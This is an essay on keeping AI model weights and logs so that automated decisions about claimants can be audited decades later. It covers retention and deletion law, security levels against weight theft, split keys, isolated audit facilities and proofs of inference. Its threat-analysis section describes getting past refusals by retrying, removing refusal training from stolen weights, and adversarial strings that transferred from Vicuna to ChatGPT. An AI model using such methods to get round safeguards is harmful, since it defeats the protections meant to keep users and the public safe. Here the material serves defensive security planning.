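American regulators once came closer to requiring companies to keep the decision-making system itself. In 2015, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees US futures markets, proposed Regulation Automated Trading. It would have required firms that traded by algorithm to keep their source code, with a history of changes, and let officials inspect it without a subpoena. The firms objected strongly to handing over their most valuable secrets. A revised version in 2016 would have required a subpoena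 or a special vote of the commission before officials could see the code. The CFTC withdrew the proposal in 2020.

The dispute over the CFTC's proposal was mostly about who could see the source code. Trading firms already had good reasons to store it, and a rule that required storage but let courts decide who could see it might have met less opposition. A similar rule for AI could require a company to keep the weights of any system that makes important decisions about people, and let it keep them on its own premises until a court orders a test. Copying the CFTC's proposal would not be enough, because source code doesn't include the weights.

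### Court orders to preserve records

Where no general law requires retention, an early lawsuit may be an auditor's best way to have records preserved. In the US, anyone who reasonably expects to be sued must preserve relevant evidence, including electronic files, and a judge can punish those who don't. A claimant who sued in 2036 could ask the court to order the agency and its supplier to keep the model, the software and the logs. If nobody complained until 2050, the duty would probably arise long after the files were gone.

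The best-known preservation order in an AI case was broad, but it covered only ChatGPT's outputs and not the models that produced them. In May 2025, in a copyright case brought by *The New York Times* and other publishers, a judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT's output logs, including conversations that users had deleted. OpenAI objected that this conflicted with its promises to users, and its general duty to save new conversations ended that September. The logs may have been enough for the publishers, who wanted to see whether ChatGPT had reproduced their articles. A claimant who wants to know whether a different address would have changed a decision should ask for an order that names the weights and the runtime environment.

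### Duties to delete

Other laws restrict what organizations may keep. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires them to keep personal data no longer than they need it, and lets people demand its erasure in some circumstances. Its exceptions for legal obligations and legal claims would probably justify keeping the file of a claimant who has already appealed. It's harder to justify keeping a million people's complete medical files for 15 years because a few of them might ask for an audit.

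Lawmakers could remove most of this conflict by setting a fixed retention period for records of automated decisions, since the agency would then be legally required to keep them. The agency could also let claimants choose longer storage on the reply form sent with a refusal letter. Someone who has lost a claim has good reason to want the evidence kept, and might agree.

Keeping the weights raises a separate privacy question, because a model can sometimes reproduce personal details from its training data. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, said a regulator could order a company to erase a model trained on unlawfully processed data if a milder measure wouldn't be enough.

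The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has already made companies delete models built with misused data, which takes away what they gained from the misuse. In 2021, it settled a case against Everalbum, a photo-storage company that had used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition, and required it to delete the resulting models and algorithms. In 2022, it imposed a similar requirement on WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, over data that one of its apps had collected from children.

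The law can also require companies to destroy evidence. In 2023, the FTC accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using facial recognition that wrongly identified customers as shoplifters. The settlement banned the company from using the technology for security for five years and required it to delete the images it had collected, along with any algorithms developed from them. A customer whom staff had wrongly stopped might later want to know how often the system misidentified people who looked similar, but once the company had complied, nobody could test the parts of the system the order covered.

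A regulator could instead forbid the company to use the model and have a court or another neutral body hold one sealed copy until the deadline for claims passed. The company would still lose the benefit of the data. But the people whose pictures the company took would have to accept that the model still existed, and some of them may have complained because they wanted it gone.

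## Threat analysis: the security cost of keeping old weights

Weights kept so that an auditor can run a model in 2050 could be stolen at any time before then. A company that archives its weights has to guard them for years after the model stops earning money, and a single theft can't be undone. This is the best argument for deleting old models. At the current pace of AI development, though, most models that are a year or two old would offer a thief little that isn't already free to download. A model that hardly anyone uses is also easier to secure than one that serves customers all day.

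### What a thief would get

A company that hosts a model can filter requests, close accounts and withdraw the model, but someone who holds the weights can avoid these controls. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that people with the weights can often easily reverse refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests. When AISI tested DeepSeek V4-Pro, whose weights are public, the model occasionally refused a hacking task, and the testers got past these refusals by retrying a few times. AISI calls the risk from publishing a dangerous model irreversible, because people can keep and pass on copies that nobody monitors. The same is true of a stolen model once the thief shares it.

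RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) found that a thief needs only two other things to use stolen weights: computing power, which it put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, and the model's architecture, which the thief might be able to infer from the weights. A stolen replay archive would be more useful than the weights alone, because it also holds the architecture code, the inference engine and tested instructions for starting the system. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) adds that source code and documentation can reveal a developer's methods, which could help a rival build new models.

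The law may treat an archived model much like one in use. Anthropic (2026) proposes a legal framework in which storing a powerful model can create a catastrophic risk, just as developing or deploying it can. Theft of its weights would count as a critical safety incident.

None of this matters much if the benefits agent runs on a model whose weights are already public. As RAND points out, guarding particular copies of such a model has no value. The agency would still have to protect its claimants' records and any adapter it had trained on them.

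### Attackers and security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff. It then defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by which attackers each should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it requires for stored weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Encryption where possible, and a record of access |
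| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Weights only on servers, with every copy monitored |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Central storage, and software that makes copying difficult |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, with hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, and no back-up way to recover keys |

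In 2024, RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve and thought companies would need help from national security agencies. Everyday practice was far below that level. A speaker in *Security*, a 2025 talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, said developers sometimes still kept weights on their laptops.

Laboratories and governments have made some progress since then. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it began applying the third level of its own safety scale, which includes stronger protection of weights (Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025)). But according to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a repost of Anthropic's February 2026 announcement, the company thought it might be unable to meet the higher levels alone, and cited RAND's finding.

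*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) gives a first set of requirements for SL5. Its June version has 43 controls and aims for that level by 2028 or 2029. It starts with buildings, hardware and staff because these take years to plan. In July 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a draft with more basic recommendations, *AI Data Center Security Analysis*.

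If the target is met, the agency could use an SL5 site in 2035. An archive would also be easier to protect than the services RAND considered. RAND assumed that models had to be online almost constantly, which limits how far a company can isolate them. An archived model can stay disconnected except during audits and about ten restart tests over 15 years.

### Many copies or few

Archivists protect files by making more copies. The best-known example is LOCKSS ("Lots of Copies Keep Stuff Safe"), a Stanford program that Rosenthal helped to start. Libraries in the program each keep a copy of the same journals. Their computers regularly compare hashes of the copies (a "fixity check"), and a library with a damaged file replaces it from the others.

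Security specialists want fewer copies of model weights and tighter limits on access. RAND lists 38 methods of stealing weights, one of which is finding an extra, less secure copy, and warns that such a copy can defeat an otherwise thorough defense. Some of its experts wanted companies to limit access to a few dozen people at most, though others thought this unnecessary or unworkable.

Suppose that over 15 years each copy has a 20% chance of loss (d) and a 1% chance of theft (t), independently of the others. With n copies:

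chance that all are lost = dⁿ

chance that at least one is stolen = 1 − (1 − t)ⁿ

| Copies | All lost | At least one stolen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 3% |
| 6 | 0.006% | 5.9% |

I made these rates up, but any others would show the same conflict. Fixity checks would further reduce the chance of loss, because the archivists could repair a damaged copy while the others were still good, but they wouldn't reduce the chance of theft. Losing every copy would harm claimants, who would lose the chance of a replay, while a theft could harm people who never dealt with the agency.

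### Encrypted copies and split keys

Encryption removes much of the conflict between keeping many copies of the weights and keeping them secret. Six libraries can each store an encrypted copy and check its hash regularly without being able to read the weights. Only the key has to stay secret, and a key for the AES-256 cipher is just 32 bytes long.

RAND's SL5 benchmark rules out any alternative way of retrieving keys, which makes sense as a protection against theft. But if an encrypted archive has only one key and someone loses that key, the model is lost forever.

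Secret sharing, which Adi Shamir published in 1979, splits the key to the archived weights into shares. If the key is 7, the archivist can draw a straight line that passes through 7 at position zero and rises by 3 at each step. The line's values at positions one, two and three are 10, 13 and 16, and each holder gets one of these points. Any two holders can redraw the line and find the 7, but one holder can't, because a line through a single point could lead to any key. To require three holders instead of two, the archivist uses a parabola. Real systems do the arithmetic modulo a large prime number, so that too few shares reveal nothing about the key, however powerful the thief's computer is.

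With the same rates of loss and theft for each share, and assuming the thief already has an encrypted copy, the odds are:

| Shares | Needed to rebuild the key | Key lost | Key stolen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20% | 1% |
| 5 | 3 | 5.8% | 0.001% |
| 7 | 3 | 0.5% | 0.003% |

Seven shares, any three of which are enough to open the archive, seem about right. The holders could be the agency, the supplier, a court, the national archive, an ombudsman, a university and a disability charity. The agency and the supplier couldn't open the archive by themselves or block an audit by refusing to cooperate. If one holder lost a share, three of the others could meet and issue new ones. The calculation assumes that the holders fail independently. If all seven kept their shares with the same cloud company, one break-in could expose them all.

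A single trusted custodian, as in an escrow agreement, would be simpler. However, a vault holding hundreds of companies' models would attract the most capable attackers, and one dishonest employee might be enough to compromise it. The custodian could instead store the encrypted files without holding any shares of the keys.

### Letting auditors ask questions without the weights

Auditors need to see the model's answers but not its weights, so the holders of the key could unlock the model inside an isolated facility, where auditors would submit a claim file and receive the output.

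RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes an SL5 design that would suit this purpose. It divides the site into zones and uses data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction. *Security Architecture*, part of the SL5 standard, also calls for a physical limit on how fast data can leave the area that holds the weights, so that a thief can't get them out even if the other defenses fail.

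Such a limit could be far stricter for an audit than for a public service. Suppose the outgoing link carries 10 kilobytes a second. If the auditor compares two versions of a claim with 1,500 runs of each, and every run produces 10,000 tokens at four bytes per token, the output comes to 120 megabytes:

120 MB / 10 kB per second = 12,000 s, or 3 hours 20 minutes

A model of one terabyte would take more than three years to leave by the same route:

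1 TB / 10 kB per second = 100,000,000 s

A thief could shorten this by first rounding the weights to four bits, but would still need over nine months.

The auditor shouldn't receive every logit. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and two bytes per logit, one run of 10,000 tokens would produce two gigabytes of logits. RAND also lists ways to copy a model by studying its outputs, and full logits would make this easier. The facility could instead run the auditor's statistical tests internally and send out only the results.

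Both sides also need some assurance about what happens inside. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a protected part of a processor that keeps its memory encrypted and can sign a statement of which program it has loaded. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues) uses enclaves to test a model when the provider and the auditor don't trust each other. The auditor can verify which model is answering without seeing the model, and the provider doesn't see the test questions. Enclaves add little delay. *Mind the Trust Gap* (Hazy Research, 2025) measured less than 1% for a 32-billion-weight Qwen model on inputs of about 8,000 tokens, using an unaudited prototype on an H100.

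A key server can also withhold a model's key until the hardware proves that it has loaded the right software. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports that Google uses this rule for the credentials in one of its services, and that Anthropic has sketched a similar scheme for releasing keys. It also notes that NVIDIA excludes sophisticated physical attacks from the threat model for the H100's enclave.

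That exclusion matters more as the hardware ages. By 2050, researchers will have had 15 years to find ways to extract the signing key from a chip made in 2035. Someone with that key could make an ordinary computer pass as an enclave and obtain the decryption key for the weights. The manufacturer may also have stopped running the service that checks the signatures. I would use enclaves only as an extra precaution inside a guarded building.

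### Old software that nobody can patch

Anyone who replays the 2035 system has to run its old software, with every security flaw that people have discovered since. Attackers often use old flaws. RAND describes how the SamSam ransomware attacked computers between 2015 and 2018 through flaws identified between 2010 and 2012. The theft at the password manager LastPass began with a flaw in a media program on an employee's home computer, more than two years after a fix was available.

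AI has made these attacks cheaper because it can use a published fix to find the flaw and exploit it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the open model GLM 5.3 turned fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each, before users had received the updates. An attacker in 2050 would have 15 years of published fixes to work from.

Updating the archived software could change the model's output, so an exact replay has to use the old version, including its security flaws. For repeated runs, engineers could patch a second copy and use saved prompts to check that the distribution of its answers hasn't changed.

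A disconnected machine could still be attacked through the case file. A scanned medical form from 2035 might exploit a flaw in the program that reads images. RAND also lists prompts that make a system run code among the routes to the weights. The facility should treat every file as hostile, take tool results only from the record and restore the machine from a clean image after each case. The computers that handle the auditor's requests and check the outgoing text can run current software.

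### Whether the danger fades

A stolen model is most useful to a thief while it can do things that public models can't. AISI found in July 2026 that GLM-5.2, then the most capable open model at hacking, matched closed models released four months earlier on short tasks and less than seven months earlier on a long simulated attack. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI put the gap for October 2026 at six to seven months. For general ability, it found an average gap of four months since January 2026. Individual results vary, and *How far behind are open models* records one gap of about ten months.

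If open models stay less than a year behind closed ones, a typical closed model from 2035 would give a thief little advantage over open models by the end of 2036. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card caught up with frontier models within a year, so a thief with limited hardware would soon have a better option than running a large old model.

The decline may be slower in some cases. AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Companies might stop publishing weights, or governments might stop them from doing so. The gap also covers only closed models that companies have released, so it probably understates the lead of a model kept for internal use. Anthropic's promise to preserve its weights includes some of these internal models.

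*Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026) proposes that companies give extra protection to internal models that add risk beyond that of their best public model. An archive could apply a similar test every year by comparing each stored model with the best open-weight model, then relax protection for any that no longer added risk. This would also make audits cheaper.

Any comparison between the old weights and newer public models has to cover dangerous knowledge as well as general ability. A list of software flaws from 2035 loses value as people install fixes, but a method for making a virus more contagious would work just as well in 2050. Whether the old weights add to that danger depends on what information the newer models can provide. If their developers removed such material from the training data and the developer of the 2035 model didn't, the old model could remain the best source for decades.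 A model trained on restricted biological data might never become safe to release.

Old weights can also help attackers find flaws in newer models. With the weights, an attacker can calculate how each change to a prompt affects the chance of a harmful answer, which isn't possible through an ordinary chat service. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues used this method on Vicuna, an open model, to find strings of text that overcame its refusals. Some of the strings also worked on ChatGPT, whose weights they had never seen. Vicuna's developers had trained it on conversations with ChatGPT, which may be part of the reason. A company's 2036 model could have at least as much in common with its 2035 model as Vicuna had with ChatGPT, through similar data or training methods. The company's 2050 model might bear little resemblance to the 2035 one, but outsiders can't easily judge that, so the archivist would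 have to ask the company.

### Cryptography that has to last

The encryption, signatures and timestamps that protect an archive in 2035 have to stay secure until 2050, and cryptography is changing quickly. In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. Their joint statement says that the weaknesses aren't an immediate threat to the public and don't affect the new US post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. The statement doesn't name the affected algorithms or describe the methods. Both companies plan to move their systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027.

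Newer cryptographic methods can fail too. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that the company's researchers had used Claude Mythos Preview to significantly weaken HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and to improve an attack on a shortened version of AES. Neither result affected any system in use. An archivist may struggle to judge such news. Cryptographer Matthew Green's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that anyone can check a complete attack by running the code, but checking a subtler speed-up may require an expert.

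The consequences depend on whether the cryptography keeps the weights secret or proves that nobody has altered them.

An archive can't strengthen the encryption on a copy that has already been stolen. If a thief copies the encrypted weights in 2035 and someone breaks the cipher in 2045, the thief can read them, even if the archive re-encrypted its own copies in 2040. The US National Security Agency says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later, according to Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*. The encryption therefore has to be strong enough from the first day to last as long as the weights are dangerous.

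The agency can reduce this risk by avoiding public-key cryptography, the kind that large quantum computers would break. Websites need it because strangers have to agree on a key over the internet, but an archivist can encrypt the weights with AES-256 and hand the key shares to their holders in person. Encrypting the weights again with an unrelated cipher and a separate key would protect them unless both ciphers failed.

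The claimants' records may need to stay secret longer than the weights. A typical model might be harmless by 2037, but a 52-year-old's medical history could still embarrass or harm them in 2065.

Proof that a file is unaltered can last indefinitely if someone renews it in time. Suppose a timestamping service signs the hash of the weights in 2035. In 2042, before anyone can forge that signature, another service uses a newer method to sign the hash and the old signature together. If the first method is broken in 2045, a forger could produce a false signature dated 2035 but couldn't add it to the 2042 record. A first renewal in 2046 would be too late, because the 2035 signature could by then be a forgery. The Evidence Record Syntax, a 2007 internet standard, sets out a renewal procedure of this kind.

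### Publishing a hash at the time of the decision

If the agency publishes the hash of its weights in 2035, it can't swap in a more lenient model later without anyone noticing. The hash is only 64 characters long in its usual form, so libraries, newspapers and foreign archives can keep copies at almost no cost.

A dishonest agency might prepare a harsh model and a lenient one with the same hash. In 2017, researchers made two different files with the same hash under SHA-1, an older method. Matching a hash that someone else has already published is much harder. Publishing two hashes made by unrelated methods, such as SHA-256 and SHA-3, would protect against both kinds of fraud unless both methods failed.

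The agency should also tie each decision to the weights. It could put the weights' hash in every decision record, hash each record, and then hash the results in pairs repeatedly until one hash remains for the day. With a million claims a year, or about 2,700 a day, this takes 12 rounds of pairing. The agency publishes the final hash and gives each claimant the 12 other hashes (384 bytes in total) needed to recalculate it from their own record. Each record should also contain a random number, so that someone who knows most of a claimant's details can't guess the rest and use the hash to confirm the guess.

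These hashes prove that the agency hasn't changed its story since 2035, but it could have recorded the wrong model in the first place.

### Proving which model answered

A zero-knowledge proof can rule that out without revealing the weights. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains how. The operator first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes the weights and lets the operator prove facts about them later. The software then rewrites the model's calculations as equations in whole numbers modulo a prime. For long sums it uses a method called sumcheck, which can check a sum of 4,096 terms in 12 short rounds. In each round the checker picks a random number and the operator has to give a consistent answer, which is almost impossible if the claimed total is false.

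Proving time has fallen a long way. The earlier estimate of 23 days for 2,000 tokens was based on zkLLM, which, according to *DiFR*, took 986 seconds to commit to a Llama model with 13 billion weights and 803 seconds to prove one pass. The estimate multiplies the 986 seconds by 2,000, but an operator has to commit to fixed weights only once, as Xia and colleagues point out. The 803 seconds covered a pass over 2,048 tokens, so if one pass over the logged text is enough, the total is about half an hour.

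Newer systems prove a whole generated text at once. DeepProve handles 86 tokens a minute on a CPU server for a Gemma model with 270 million weights, so 10,000 tokens would take almost two hours. At that rate, an agency with a million such claims a year would need about 220 servers running constantly, and it would probably use a far larger model. The company Attestable reports 53 tokens a second for a Gemma model with 31 billion weights on one H100, or about three minutes for 10,000 tokens. noze points out that this system accepts at most 16,000 tokens, so a claim with 40,000 tokens of medical records wouldn't fit.

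*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a much faster method that reveals the values along one path through the network. The method commits to a whole run in 5.8 milliseconds, while zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove inference on the same 7-billion-weight Llama model. However, each proof is about 3.4 megabytes and includes some of the weights, so an operator that wanted to keep the weights secret would have to limit the number of proofs.

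The provers that Xia and colleagues measured convert the model to whole numbers or fixed-point numbers, so the proof covers a slightly different model unless the agency used the converted version to decide claims. Many also rely on elliptic curves, which a large quantum computer could break. By 2050, someone might be able to forge a proof dated 2035, so the agency should timestamp its proofs and renew the timestamps. Proofs based on hashes would probably be more secure against quantum computers, but Xia and colleagues found no such system that could handle a whole large language model.

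A stored proof can show that the committed model produced the refusal from a particular file, but finding out what the model would have done with a different address requires another run. If a custodian still has the weights, the auditor can ask new questions and demand a proof of each answer. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) demonstrates something similar by proving a committed model's score on text that an auditor has chosen. For 512 tokens, the parts of the calculation that it covers took from 16 seconds for a model with 125 million weights to 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. An isolated facility could use such proofs to show an auditor who wasn't allowed inside that the answers came from the committed model.

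Proofs are most useful when the weights can't be kept, for instance because a regulator has ordered a company to delete them. The company could generate proofs for its disputed decisions before deleting the model. A claimant could then still confirm in 2050 which model had refused the claim.
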